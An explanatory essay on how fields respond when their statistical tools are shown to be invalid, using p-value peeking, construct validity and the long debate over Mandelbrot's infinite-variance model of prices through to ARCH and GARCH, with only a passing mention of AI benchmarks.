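# How research fields respond when critics show that their statistical tools are invalid, and what this suggests about AI evaluation

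## What does it mean for a field's statistical tools to be invalid?

Quantitative research fields share a few statistical tools, such as a measure of how spread out the data are, a test that distinguishes an effect from chance, or an exam or questionnaire whose score represents some ability. Sometimes a critic argues that one of these tools does not work, and that results based on it mean less than the field believes. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot argued this about finance in 1963. Psychologists, geneticists and brain-imaging researchers have also faced such criticism, and there is now a similar dispute about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems.

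A simple example is the number of calls that each of 51 million AT&T customers received in a single day, which Newman plots in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Anyone can compute the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, from these numbers. But most people receive only a few calls a day, and one customer, who received 375,746, is enough to push the standard deviation above 52. On another day the busiest line might get half as many calls, or three times as many, and the standard deviation would change with it. If the pattern Newman fits to the data continues without limit, the true variance is infinite, and the computed standard deviation never settles, however many customers we include.

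### Variance, the normal curve and heavy tails

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Five men who are 170, 175, 180, 185 and 190 centimetres tall have a mean height of 180. Their distances from the mean are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and the squares of those distances average 50, which is the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 7 centimetres. Squaring gives heights far from the mean much more weight. If the tallest man on record, at 272 centimetres, took the place of the last man, the variance would rise from 50 to about 1,454.

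People's heights vary far less than the populations of towns and cities. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas Newman estimates that the largest US city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. Heights roughly follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape on which about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than the normal curve does, though the two may look almost the same in the middle. NIST's *Cauchy Distribution*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, describes a classic example that looks similar to the normal curve but has much heavier tails.

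Suppose the normal and Cauchy curves are both scaled so that half of all values fall within one unit of the centre. About one normal value in 1,300 then falls more than five units from the centre, compared with about one Cauchy value in eight. Beyond ten units, the figures are one in 65 billion for the normal curve and one in sixteen for the Cauchy. As a result, according to NIST, 1,000 Cauchy observations estimate the mean and standard deviation no better than a single observation does.

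The tail exponent, *a*, measures the speed of that decline. The chance of a value larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*, so doubling *x* divides the chance by 2 when *a* is 1, by 4 when it is 2 and by 8 when it is 3. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. At 2 or below, the variance is infinite, and at 1 or below, a quantity that is always positive also has an infinite mean. Newman estimated the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher than the tail exponent, so the table subtracts 1 from the estimates it includes.

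| Quantity | Tail exponent | Share of large values left when the threshold doubles | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths per head of population, wars of 1816–1980 | 0.80 | 57% | infinite | infinite |
| Population of US cities | 1.30 | 41% | finite | infinite |
| Copies sold of US bestsellers | 2.51 | 18% | finite | finite |

Infinite variance matters because many routine statistical methods depend on the central limit theorem. Under the theorem, the average of many independent observations varies from sample to sample along a normal curve, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves the error. But the theorem requires a finite variance, as *Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025) explains. For a quantity with the same tail exponent as city populations,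 halving the error takes about twenty times the data, and the errors don't follow a normal curve however large the sample.

### Three different charges

The assumption charge is that the mathematics behind a tool assumes something false about the data. Mandelbrot made this charge when he claimed that price changes have infinite variance. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) extends it to data with finite variance. The sum of many observations can have a distribution that is normal in the centre but still heavy in the tails, and the tails determine much of what matters.

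Many tests also assume that observations are independent, which is false for measurements of thirty teeth from three patients. *Statistical errors and reporting deficiencies in clinical prosthodontic publications, 2019–2024* reviewed 119 studies in the branch of dentistry that replaces missing teeth. It found major statistical errors in 41 of them, and 31 of those 41 violated the independence assumption.

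Another critic may set aside the tool's assumptions and ask how often it gives a wrong answer. This is the error-rate charge, and it relies on two terms, the p-value and the false-positive rate. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten flips. A fair coin shows the same face nine or ten times in 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.02. People often misread this as the probability that the coin is fair. By convention, significance testing counts a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The false-positive rate is how often a test reports an effect where none exists. Someone who calls a coin biased whenever at least nine of ten flips match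 will be wrong about roughly 2.1% of fair coins.

Now suppose the same person also checks after six flips, and stops there if all six land the same way. That result has a p-value of 0.03, so each check is acceptable on its own. Together, though, the two checks wrongly flag 44 in 1,024 fair coins as biased, exactly double the earlier rate.

Companies run into this problem daily with A/B tests, which randomly assign visitors to one of two versions of a web page and compare the results. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) describes a site owner who checks the results after every visitor and stops at the first significant difference, or after 150 visitors if there is none. The owner's dashboard gives a false-positive rate of 5%, but when the two versions are equivalent, the owner will find a significant difference 26.1% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh,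 2015) notes that this rate reaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of visitors.

Every test makes mistakes, but a test is invalid in this sense when it makes them at a different rate from the one stated. García-Pérez (2012), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, quotes a colleague's remark that "it is a statistician's duty to be wrong the stated number of times". This criticism overlaps with the criticism that a test's assumptions are false. Peeking at the data, for example, changes the error rate by breaking the assumption that the experimenter fixed the sample size in advance. But some tests keep their stated error rate even when the data are not normal, and a simulation can often measure the error rate directly, without anyone settling what the true distribution is.

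A test can satisfy its assumptions, have exactly its stated error rate, and still measure the wrong thing. A textbook from Guilford Press (2018) discusses a "loud voice" test of extroversion and remarks that it would do little to predict who will make a good telemarketer. A sound meter might well give the same person 71 decibels on Monday and 72 on Tuesday. Such a score is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements come out nearly the same. But it lacks validity, which the National Academies' *Tests as Measurements* explains as the question of what the test measures and what anyone may conclude from the result. The construct is the attribute that a test is meant to capture but cannot observe directly, here extroversion. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

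The measurement charge is that the number does not represent the attribute it is named for. A test can fail in this way by leaving out an important part of the attribute or by also measuring something else. An arithmetic exam full of long word problems partly measures reading. For that reason, the National Academies point out, reading a test aloud to a student with certain disabilities can be fair for a mathematics test but not for a reading test. Practice on the actual exam questions is another problem, because it can raise the score without improving the skill.

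The charges call for different repairs. A corrected threshold can fix peeking, and a programmer can build it into software. A failed assumption may call for a different test or a different model of the data. Neither repair helps with the loud-voice test. A larger sample doesn't help either, because ten thousand decibel readings would measure loudness very precisely but still not measure what the test is meant to measure.

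### Reject, absorb or domesticate

A field that faces one of these charges can respond in three broad ways. It can reject the critique, denying or ignoring it so that routine practice stays the same. It can absorb the critique, changing routine practice as the critic demands, including how researchers read older results. Or it can domesticate the critique, conceding the critic's facts but restating them so that the main tools and most past results survive.

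Speeches and editorials are a poor guide to which of these has happened. Four things are easier to check.

| Sign | Reject | Absorb | Domesticate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | teach the old tool and omit the objection | teach the replacement as the normal method | teach the old tool and add the objection as a warning or special case |
| Software | keeps the old default | makes the new method the default | offers the new method as an option |
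| Journals | accept the old analysis as before | require the new one | ask for a caveat or an extra check |
| Older results | stand | researchers recompute them and withdraw those that fail | stand, with a few exceptions |

Textbooks change slowly, partly because journals do. Wasserstein and Lazar recount how the statistician George Cobb asked why so many colleges teach the 0.05 threshold, and answered that journal editors still use it. He then asked why people still use it, and answered that they had been taught it in college. A single journal can break out of this circle, as *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* did when its editors banned p-values in 2015, but one journal's ban is little evidence about a discipline until others follow.

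A software default affects even people who never read the debate. Johari and colleagues devised p-values that stay correct however often the user checks the results, and a large commercial platform launched the method in January 2015 for thousands of clients. Those clients could keep checking their dashboards as before without learning new theory.

Recomputing old results is the most demanding sign of absorption, because it can overturn researchers' own findings. García-Pérez gives an example from research on perception, in which a team used ordinary regression to compare two estimates of the same sensitivity. Ordinary regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data, assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis is measured without error. The team got a slope of 0.908 and concluded that the estimates differed, since equal estimates should give a slope of 1. García-Pérez refitted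 the data with a method that allows for error in both variables and got a slope of 0.963, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the conclusion reversed. Corrections to single papers like this are fairly common in psychology, but absorption would mean going back through all the studies that used the faulty method.

Teaching, research and applied work can respond differently within one field, so the signs do not always agree. In psychology, simple rules for repeated testing have existed for years. Under one of them, by the psychologist Robert Frick, the researcher stops and reports an effect if the p-value falls below 0.01, stops and reports none if it rises above 0.36, and otherwise collects more data. For a common test of paired measurements, this holds the false-positive rate at 5%. The rule seems to be a usable substitute, meaning one that an ordinary researcher can apply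 with the data, software and training at hand. But when García-Pérez searched in May 2012, only one of the nine papers citing Frick reported using the rule, and that one had done so unintentionally. Medical researchers had used comparable methods for decades. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, between 20% and 60% admitted to various forms of peeking and optional stopping.

Web experiments show the same split more than a decade after the 2015 launch. In *Let Them Peek*, a paper from Meta, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) report that standard platforms still use fixed-length tests, that experimenters still frequently stop them early, and that large platforms rarely adopt designs with planned interim looks. One obstacle is that product teams dislike an early-stopping rule that also changes the final test. The Meta design therefore leaves the final test unchanged and adds corrected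 boundaries for stopping sooner. It cut the average running time by 43% on about 2,000 online experiments. So the research literature and some commercial software have largely absorbed this critique, but much daily practice has not changed.

A field that domesticates a critique is not necessarily at fault, because critics can be partly wrong and the field may have good reason to keep its tools. *Beyond the p-value*, a review of sports-science papers, correctly notes that researchers seldom report testing whether their data meet the assumptions of their methods. But the recommended remedy, taught in introductory textbooks, is to test the assumptions first and choose the main test based on the results, and García-Pérez cites many studies showing that this distorts the error rate. Researchers would do better to start with a test that tolerates the violation, as some classical tests do. A field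 can therefore be right to domesticate the critique by conceding that its data are not normal and continuing to use one of those tests.

Domestication is justified if someone has shown that the surviving tools work under the conditions the critic described. If the critic says the variance is infinite, simulations with mildly skewed data do not show this. For a harsher check, NIST suggests running any test that assumes normality on data from the Cauchy distribution.

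## What did Mandelbrot say about prices, and was he right?

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed the model of prices that Mandelbrot later attacked. In this model a price follows a random walk. Each change is independent of earlier ones, and the changes over any fixed period follow a normal curve centred on zero. The variance of these changes grows in proportion to the length of the period, so their standard deviation grows with its square root. If the standard deviation of a stock's daily changes is 1%, over sixteen days it is 4%.

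The central limit theorem made this plausible, because a day's price change is the sum of many small changes from one trade to the next. Economists later applied the model to the logarithm of the price, whose changes are roughly percentage changes. The early tests seemed to support it. The statistician Maurice Kendall found that weekly changes in British shares were approximately normal. But *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (Fama, 1965) recounts that Kendall dropped some of the changes in one series because they were so extreme.

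In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, Mandelbrot (1963) argued that large price changes are far too common to fit a normal curve. Economists had known this since 1915. Some traced each large change to a particular cause and removed that change from the data. Others assumed that a few changes came from a second, much wider normal curve. Mandelbrot replied that the first method relied on an arbitrary cut-off, because there was often no gap between the outliers and the other changes, and that the second needed more and more curves to match the data. He proposed instead that price changes have infinite variance.

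Mandelbrot's 1962 abstract, reprinted with a later edition of *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963), also mentions that the sample variance takes very different values at different times. This could be because the variance is infinite, so no sample can measure it, or because it is finite but changes from one period to another. He chose the first explanation, and much of the later argument is about whether he should have chosen the second.

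### Stable distributions

Mandelbrot replaced the normal curve with stable distributions, a family that the French mathematician Paul Lévy had described in the 1920s. A distribution is stable if adding independent draws from it gives a distribution of the same shape, apart from its centre and width. The normal curve is stable, so if daily price changes are independent and normal, weekly and monthly changes are normal too. Lévy showed that many other distributions are also stable, but all of these have infinite variance.

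The exponent alpha, which is above 0 and at most 2, sets how heavy the tails are. The distribution is normal when alpha is 2, and the Cauchy distribution has an alpha of 1. Below 2, alpha is also the tail exponent. Mandelbrot put alpha for price changes between 1 and 2, where the mean is finite but the variance is not.

Alpha also determines how widths combine. If two independent stable variables have the same alpha and widths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the width *s* of their sum satisfies *s*^alpha = *s*₁^alpha + *s*₂^alpha. When alpha is 2, this is the rule that variances add. The width of price changes over *T* days therefore grows as *T*^(1/alpha). With an alpha of 1.7, the width of sixteen-day changes is about 5.1 times the daily width, compared with 4 times in Bachelier's model.

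We can see why the variance is infinite by sorting price changes by size into bands of 1 to 2 units, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. With a tail exponent of 1.7, changes in each band are about 3.25 times rarer than in the band before, but their squares are four times as large. Each band therefore adds about 1.23 times as much to the variance as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

Mandelbrot also had a theoretical reason for choosing this family. Stable distributions are the only possible limits for sums of independent, identically distributed variables. Bachelier's argument about adding up many small changes therefore still works if those changes have infinite variance, but it leads to a stable distribution with an alpha below 2. So Fama saw the new model as broadening Bachelier's rather than contradicting it.

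In Bachelier's model, a large monthly price move is usually the total of many small daily ones, while in Mandelbrot's model most of it usually happens on a few days. If prices move as Mandelbrot described, an investor who has placed a stop-loss order (an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level) may find that the price has jumped past that level.

### The evidence from cotton and stocks

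Mandelbrot's published evidence came from cotton. He used daily prices from 1900 to 1905 and from 1944 to 1958, and monthly prices from 1880 to 1940. For each series he plotted the share of price changes larger than a given size, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A power-law tail becomes a straight line on such a plot, and its slope gives the exponent. The daily and monthly curves differed mainly in scale, and a stable distribution with an alpha of 1.7 matched them closely. Mandelbrot judged the fit by eye and advised readers to trace the theoretical curve onto a transparency and slide it over the data.

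Mandelbrot also tested the variance directly by calculating the second moment, the average squared change, over longer and longer stretches of daily data. The second moment never stabilized as the sample grew from 1 to 1,300 observations. Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, called this the most impressive single piece of evidence for commodity markets.

If the stable model is right, the sample variance should also tend to rise as more data is included. Squaring price changes halves their tail exponent to alpha/2, so the sum of *n* squared changes grows as *n*^(2/alpha) and their average grows as *n*^(2/alpha − 1). When alpha is 2, the power is zero and the variance does not tend to grow. When alpha is 1.7, the power is about 0.176, and 100 times as much data makes the typical sample variance 100^0.176, or about 2.25, times as large. An analyst who went from 13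 observations to 1,300 would typically see the standard deviation rise by half, even though the market had not changed. The rise is rarely smooth, because a single extreme day can increase the variance sharply and the calm days that follow then reduce it.

Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, extended the test to the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, with about 1,200 to 1,700 daily changes for each. All 30 had heavier tails than the normal curve. He then estimated alpha from graphs of the tails, from how fast the sample variance grew, and by range analysis, which compares the spread of changes over several days with the daily spread. If the sixteen-day spread is 4.2 times the daily spread, for example, alpha is about 1.93.

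| Method | Average alpha | Lowest and highest stock | Stocks above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs of the tails | 1.87–1.94 | 1.50–1.80 and 1.99–2.00 | 0 |
| Range analysis | 1.93 | 1.75 and 2.10 | 9 |
| Growth of the sample variance | 1.73 | 1.02 and 2.80 | 7 |

Fama concluded that the estimates of alpha were consistently below 2. The averages were, but some stocks' estimates were not, and a stable distribution cannot have an alpha above 2. The variance method was especially unreliable. For American Tobacco, it gave values from 0.46 to 18.54 depending on where the calculation started and ended. The results were strong evidence against the normal curve but much weaker evidence that the variance was infinite.

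Fama tested two rival explanations of the heavy tails. If news accumulates over the weekend, changes from Friday to Monday should have nearly three times the variance of other daily changes, and mixing the two would produce heavy tails. For eleven stocks, he found that the variance was only about 22% higher. He also divided the histories of five stocks into periods with different average growth, and the heavy tails appeared in every period. But he did not test whether the variance changed over time.

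### Which tools would fail, and which would survive?

If Mandelbrot was right, economists could no longer rely on some of their most common tools. Fama suggested replacements that use the size of each deviation without squaring it, because the expected size of a deviation is finite whenever alpha is above 1.

| Task | Tool that fails or weakens | Tool that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring spread | Variance and standard deviation | Mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean; fractile ranges, such as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles |
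| Fitting a line to data | Least-squares regression, which minimises squared errors | Absolute-value regression, which minimises the errors without squaring them |
| Choosing a portfolio | Harry Markowitz's method, which seeks the highest expected return for a given variance | A similar method with a different measure of spread |

Suppose a price moves by 1%, up or down, on each of 99 days and then by 20% on the hundredth. Before the last day, the mean absolute deviation and the standard deviation, both measured from zero, are 1%. After it, the mean absolute deviation is 1.19% and the standard deviation is 2.23%. Fama plotted both measures for four Dow stocks as the sample grew, and the standard deviation was more erratic for all four.

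Fama cites a result by John Wise that when alpha is between 1 and 2, least squares estimates are still correct on average and still approach the true values as data accumulate. But other methods give more precise estimates.

Mandelbrot argued that kurtosis fails too. Kurtosis compares the average fourth power of the data with the square of the variance, and economists used it to measure how peaked a distribution is. Under the stable model, it grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. The economist Paul Cootner had found lower kurtosis in fourteen-week price changes than in weekly ones, and took this as evidence that informed traders pull prices back when they stray too far. But Cootner had about 250 weekly changes and only 18 fourteen-week ones. Mandelbrot pointed out that the smaller sample would be expected to have lower kurtosis anyway, so the difference was not evidence that traders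 were pulling prices back.

The new distributions were also hard to use. Mathematicians had explicit formulas for the curve in only three special cases, including the normal distribution. Without a formula, Fama could not calculate the margin of error of an estimated alpha, so he used several methods and hoped they would bracket the true value.

### Is the variance really infinite?

Under the stable model, alpha should be the same for daily, weekly and monthly returns (the percentage gain or loss over each period). If the variance is finite, returns should instead look closer to a normal distribution as the period gets longer. Researchers can check this without settling what happens in the most extreme part of the tail.

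*The Distribution of Stock Returns* (Officer, 1972) confirmed that the tails were heavy but found several properties that did not fit the stable model. In particular, the standard deviation seemed to be a well-behaved measure of spread. *A Comparison of the Stable and Student Distributions* (Blattberg and Gonedes, 1974) argued that Student's t-distribution described stock prices better. The t-distribution is a bell-shaped curve whose tail exponent can be any positive number, so it can have both heavy tails and a finite variance.

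Peter Praetz had also favoured the Student distribution, but he had first divided the returns by their sample standard deviation. In a reply, Blattberg and Gonedes (1977) objected that the sample standard deviation is unreliable if the stable model is true, which made the test less able to tell the two models apart. Praetz defended his method by citing Officer's findings. Blattberg and Gonedes answered that those findings did not contradict simulations in which the standard deviation was a poor measure of spread for stable data. They were right about the method, because a fair test of whether the variance is infinite cannot depend on a statistic that is reliable only if the variance is finite.

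Later studies found that alpha changes with the length of the period over which returns are measured. Grabchak and Samorodnitsky's *Do Financial Returns Have Finite or Infinite Variance?* cites a 1988 paper by Akgiray and Booth in which the estimate was higher for weekly returns than for daily ones, and higher still for monthly ones. This should not happen if returns are independent draws from a stable distribution.

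Physicists then used much larger datasets to study the tail directly. In 1998 Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, analysed about 40 million five-minute price changes in the 1,000 largest US companies during 1994 and 1995. The tail exponent was 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses, over a range from two to a hundred standard deviations. With an exponent of 3, a change of ten standard deviations is eight times rarer than one of five, whereas under the normal curve it would be nearly 40 quadrillion times rarer. So Mandelbrot was right that the normal curve badly understates extreme moves, but an exponent near 3 means that the variance is finite.

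*Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices*, a follow-up paper by Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues, suggests why Mandelbrot's estimate was so much lower. They found exponents close to 3 for the S&P 500, Japan's Nikkei and Hong Kong's Hang Seng. But when they fitted only the S&P returns between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations, they got 1.6 or 1.7, almost exactly Mandelbrot's figure for cotton. He had about 2,000 observations, too few to show much of the far tail, so he may have measured the middle of the distribution and assumed that the same pattern continued outwards. This doesn't prove that cotton prices in 1900 had a finite variance, because cotton and modern share indices could differ.

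The same paper also explains how the distribution of returns can keep its shape over different periods without being stable. The S&P distribution looked much the same for periods from one minute to about four days, then slowly approached the normal curve over longer periods. Gopikrishnan and colleagues shuffled the one-minute returns and added them up again. Shuffling keeps every extreme return but breaks up the calm and turbulent spells, which in real markets can last for months. The new sums approached the normal curve quickly. The similarity across periods therefore came largely from the order of the returns, as one would expect if the variance is finite but changes over time.

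### Can a finite sample settle the question?

Some researchers disputed that an exponent near 3 rules out the stable model. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron showed that common methods overestimate the exponent when the true alpha is close to 2, so a measured value of about 3 could come from a stable distribution with alpha of about 1.8. *On the scaling of the distribution of daily price fluctuations* (2011), a study of the Mexican stock index, reports a similar error. In its simulation, 2,502 draws from a stable distribution with alpha of 1.7 gave an estimated exponent of 2.137, which would wrongly suggest a finite variance.

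The reason is that a stable distribution with an alpha near 2 looks almost normal in the middle and follows a power law only far out in the tails. Fama had already calculated that with an alpha of 1.8, only about 11 observations in 10,000 lie in the part of each tail where the true slope is visible. A sample of 1,500 days therefore has one or two such observations in each tail.

Weron's objection is therefore serious for studies that use a few thousand daily returns. It is much weaker against 40 million observations, because about 44,000 of them would lie in that part of each tail. Returns within a turbulent period are not independent, so the effective number of observations is smaller, but it is still far larger than Fama or Mandelbrot had.

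Researchers can also use the known errors of their methods to test the stable model. Annaert, De Ceuster and Hodgson (2005) got conflicting results for Australian stocks. When they fitted stable distributions, the estimates of alpha implied infinite variance, but a standard estimator of the tail exponent gave values above 2 for every stock. They simulated stable data to see which pairs of estimates it would produce, and the pair from the real data fell outside the simulated range. This favours a finite variance and answers Weron's objection more directly than another estimate of the exponent would.

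Data with finite variance can also be mistaken for data with infinite variance. Grabchak and Samorodnitsky took a distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5 and cut off its extreme values, which makes the variance finite. Sums of 50 draws still closely matched a stable distribution with infinite variance. The match was visibly poor by 300 draws, and by 1,000 the sums looked normally distributed. They argue that some cut-off is realistic for prices, because markets have rules designed to limit price movements.

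No finite sample can prove that a variance is infinite, because the distribution could always be cut off just beyond the largest observation. Researchers can establish how returns behave over the range they have seen, and that evidence mostly goes against Mandelbrot's stable model. According to Grabchak and Samorodnitsky, researchers accept that neither an exactly stable nor an exactly normal distribution fits most financial returns well. The claim that returns have power-law tails is not very controversial, but only a minority of researchers still defend infinite variance.

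### A finite variance that is hard to estimate

An exponent near 3 doesn't make the standard deviation trustworthy. In the calculation with bands that double in size, changes in each band are now one-eighth as common as in the band before. Their squares are four times as large, so each band adds half as much to the variance as the previous one, and the total is finite. Their fourth powers are sixteen times as large, so each band adds twice as much as the previous one to the fourth moment (the average fourth power), which is therefore infinite.

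The usual margin of error for a variance depends on the fourth moment. If the fourth moment is infinite, the sample variance still approaches the true value, but more slowly. With independent returns and a tail exponent of 3, its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations instead of the square root. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data instead of four, so someone with ten years of daily returns would need eighty years of them.

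Fama argued as early as 1965 that much of the practical advice did not depend on whether the variance was infinite. He wrote that even someone who thinks an infinite variance is nonsense has to admit that the standard deviation of stock returns is far more erratic than the mean absolute deviation, and may do better to use the mean absolute deviation. The later evidence supports him. It gives economists a sound reason to keep variance as a concept and to keep using the central limit theorem for average returns over long periods, but no reason to trust the standard formula for the error of a variance, which assumes a finite fourth moment.

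## How did finance keep its methods after accepting heavy tails?

Paul Cootner, whose evidence on kurtosis Mandelbrot had criticized, included Mandelbrot's paper in an influential collection on stock prices that he edited in 1964. He also wrote a five-page introduction to the paper. *Mandelbrot, Fama and the emergence of econophysics* (Salazar, 2016) quotes Cootner's warning that if Mandelbrot was right, "almost all of our statistical tools are obsolete". Cootner included least squares and most of sampling theory among these tools. He wrote that nearly all past econometric work would then be meaningless, and that he wanted some assurance that it really was useless before economists threw it away.

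Cootner exaggerated, since least squares estimates are still correct on average under Mandelbrot's model, and the mean absolute deviation still works. But he was right that economists had no usable substitute for most of their methods. Over the next two decades they built models with heavy tails and a finite variance, which let them keep almost everything on Cootner's list.

### Fama sets the tails aside

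Half of Fama's 1964 doctoral thesis was about the distribution of stock returns. The other half, on whether markets are efficient, made him famous. In a 1970 review, he called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. He expressed this with a martingale, a model in which nobody can use today's information to earn an expected profit beyond the normal return.

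That condition restricts the mean of the next price change but not its spread. The mean is finite whenever alpha is above 1, so a market can be efficient even if the variance is infinite. Mandelbrot said his model preserved the efficient-market hypothesis. Fama could therefore develop the theory without settling the argument about the tails.

In the same review, Fama still wrote that stable distributions described daily returns better than the normal curve did, citing work by Marshall Blume on shares and Richard Roll on Treasury bills. He added that economists had been reluctant to accept these results, mainly because they had many techniques for normal variables and few for stable ones. Fama and Roll tried to fill this gap by publishing tables of the stable distributions in 1968 and a method for estimating alpha in 1971, but few economists followed them. Fama later told the journalist Justin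 Fox that people didn't take up Mandelbrot's work because "it's not that tractable", as Fox reports in *Benoit Mandelbrot and finance*.

Others defended the neglect on principle. The physicist M. F. M. Osborne, who taught finance at Berkeley in 1972, told students that infinite variance was "a stew of red herring and baloney". Fox quotes his comparison with rainfall, in which a farmer needs to know how much rain falls on 99% of days. Whether a storm will wash the road away is a separate problem, which Osborne thought called for judgment about particular causes. This is reasonable advice for studying ordinary days, but much of finance, including insurance and option pricing, depends on rare, extreme events.

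### Clark's random clock

Each price change can be written as the product of a scale, which sets how turbulent the day is, and a random draw. De Bruin and Walter use this formula in *Research habits in financial modelling* to describe the choice economists faced. They could draw from a stable distribution instead of a normal one and keep the scale constant, as Mandelbrot did, or they could keep the normal distribution and let the scale vary. The Harvard economist Hendrik Houthakker had already noticed in 1961 that very large changes came in bunches, and suggested that the heavy tails might be related to a changing variance.

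Peter Clark developed this idea in 1973. In his model, the market runs on its own clock, which moves quickly on days with a lot of trading and slowly on quiet days. Given how far the clock moves in a day, that day's price change is normally distributed, with a variance proportional to the distance. Because we observe only calendar days, the price changes we see come from a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions.

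Suppose that four days in five are quiet, with a variance of 0.5, and the fifth is busy, with a variance of 3. The average variance is 1. The kurtosis of the mixture is 3 times the average squared variance, divided by the square of the average variance, which gives 6. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. A change of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 240 days in the mixture, compared with about once in 16,000 under the normal curve.

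A random clock doesn't guarantee a finite variance. Mandelbrot and Howard Taylor had shown in 1967 that price changes follow a stable distribution if the clock's movements are so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite. Clark gave the clock a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, and used trading volume to measure its speed. He found that this fitted cotton futures better than a stable distribution did. Both sides could agree that markets have quiet and busy days, and the dispute was about how extreme the busiest days were.

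### Merton's jumps

In 1976 the economist Robert Merton, building on earlier work by James Press, added occasional jumps to Bachelier's random walk. The number of jumps in a period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, and the size of each jump is normally distributed.

In Merton's model, if ordinary daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, and a jump with a standard deviation of 5% arrives on average once in 100 days, the daily variance is 1 + 25/100, or 1.25, and the kurtosis is 15. Since the days are independent, the excess over the normal distribution's 3 is divided by the number of days added together, so over a month of 21 trading days the kurtosis is only about 3.6. Actual returns also look closer to normal over longer periods, which Mandelbrot's model can't explain. But Merton's jumps arrive independently, so they don't explain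 why turbulent days come in bunches.

### ARCH and GARCH

The economist Robert Engle modelled the bunching directly in 1982. The name of his model, autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity (ARCH), means that today's variance depends on the size of recent changes. In the simplest version, ARCH(1), today's price change is a normal draw *u* multiplied by √*h*, and the variance *h* is

*h* = *a* + *b* × (yesterday's change)².

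If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the long-run variance *V* satisfies *V* = 0.5 + 0.5*V*, so *V* is 1. The kurtosis is *F*/*V*², where *F* is the average fourth power of the changes. The fourth power of a standard normal draw averages 3, so *F* is 3 times the average of *h*². Squaring the formula for *h* and averaging gives 0.25 + 0.5*V* + 0.25*F*, which is 0.75 + 0.25*F*. So *F* = 2.25 + 0.75*F*, and *F* is 9. The kurtosis is therefore also 9, three times that of the normal curve, although every random draw in the model is normal.

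A larger *b* makes the tails heavier. The tail exponents in this table follow from a theorem Harry Kesten proved in 1973.

| Coefficient *b* | Variance | Kurtosis | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | finite | 3 | none (normal curve) |
| 0.3 | finite | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | finite | 9 | 4.7 |
| 0.73 | finite | infinite | 3.0 |
| 1 | infinite | undefined | 2.0 |

Normal draws with a changing variance can produce power-law tails with an exponent near 3, like those later found in stock returns, while the overall variance stays finite.

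In ARCH(1), though, the effect of a shock fades too quickly to account for turbulent spells that last for months. With *a* and *b* at 0.5, a 4% fall raises the next day's variance to 8.5. The expected variance is 4.75 a day later and about 2.9 the day after, because its distance from the long-run value of 1 halves every day.

Tim Bollerslev's 1986 generalization, GARCH, adds a fraction of yesterday's variance to the formula. If that fraction is 0.88 and the coefficient on yesterday's squared change is 0.10, the variance's expected distance from its long-run level shrinks by 2% a day and takes about 34 trading days to halve. The kurtosis of the daily changes is then about 6.1.

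De Bruin and Walter report that these models usually produced much less kurtosis than economists measured in actual returns. But if the tail exponent is near 3, the true kurtosis is infinite and the measured value depends heavily on the sample, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Still, economists found that normal draws were often not enough. In 1987 Bollerslev replaced them with draws from a Student t-distribution, which changed the shape of the distribution as well as its scale. By the late 1990s there were so many variants that the French economists Christian Gouriéroux and Gaëlle Le Fol thought the approach had reached its limits.

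### What portfolio theory and option pricing kept

Portfolio theory needed the least repair. Fama explained why on the website he shared with the economist Kenneth French, when asked about Taleb's attack on the bell curve. In his answer, reposted on a blog as *Fama on Taleb* (2009), he wrote "Mandelbrot is right" about the fat tails, but added that most portfolio theory, and most models of risk and expected return, work for stable distributions as well as for the normal curve.

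Diversification shows what he meant. If an investor divides money equally among 16 independent stocks with the same spread, the portfolio's standard deviation is 25% of a single stock's. If returns follow a stable distribution with an alpha of 1.7, the portfolio's distribution is about 32% as wide as a single stock's. Diversifying helps less, but the investor still weighs expected return against spread. Economists could therefore accept heavy tails and go on teaching Markowitz's method, and they mostly kept variance as the measure of risk.

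They also kept Bachelier's square-root rule, under which annual volatility (the standard deviation of returns) is weekly volatility times √52. De Bruin and Walter trace this rule to the assumption of normal, independent returns. But for standard deviations, it holds for any uncorrelated returns with the same finite variance, however heavy their tails. It goes wrong when someone uses it to scale up the probability of a large loss, as many value-at-risk calculations do, or to project one turbulent week over a whole year.

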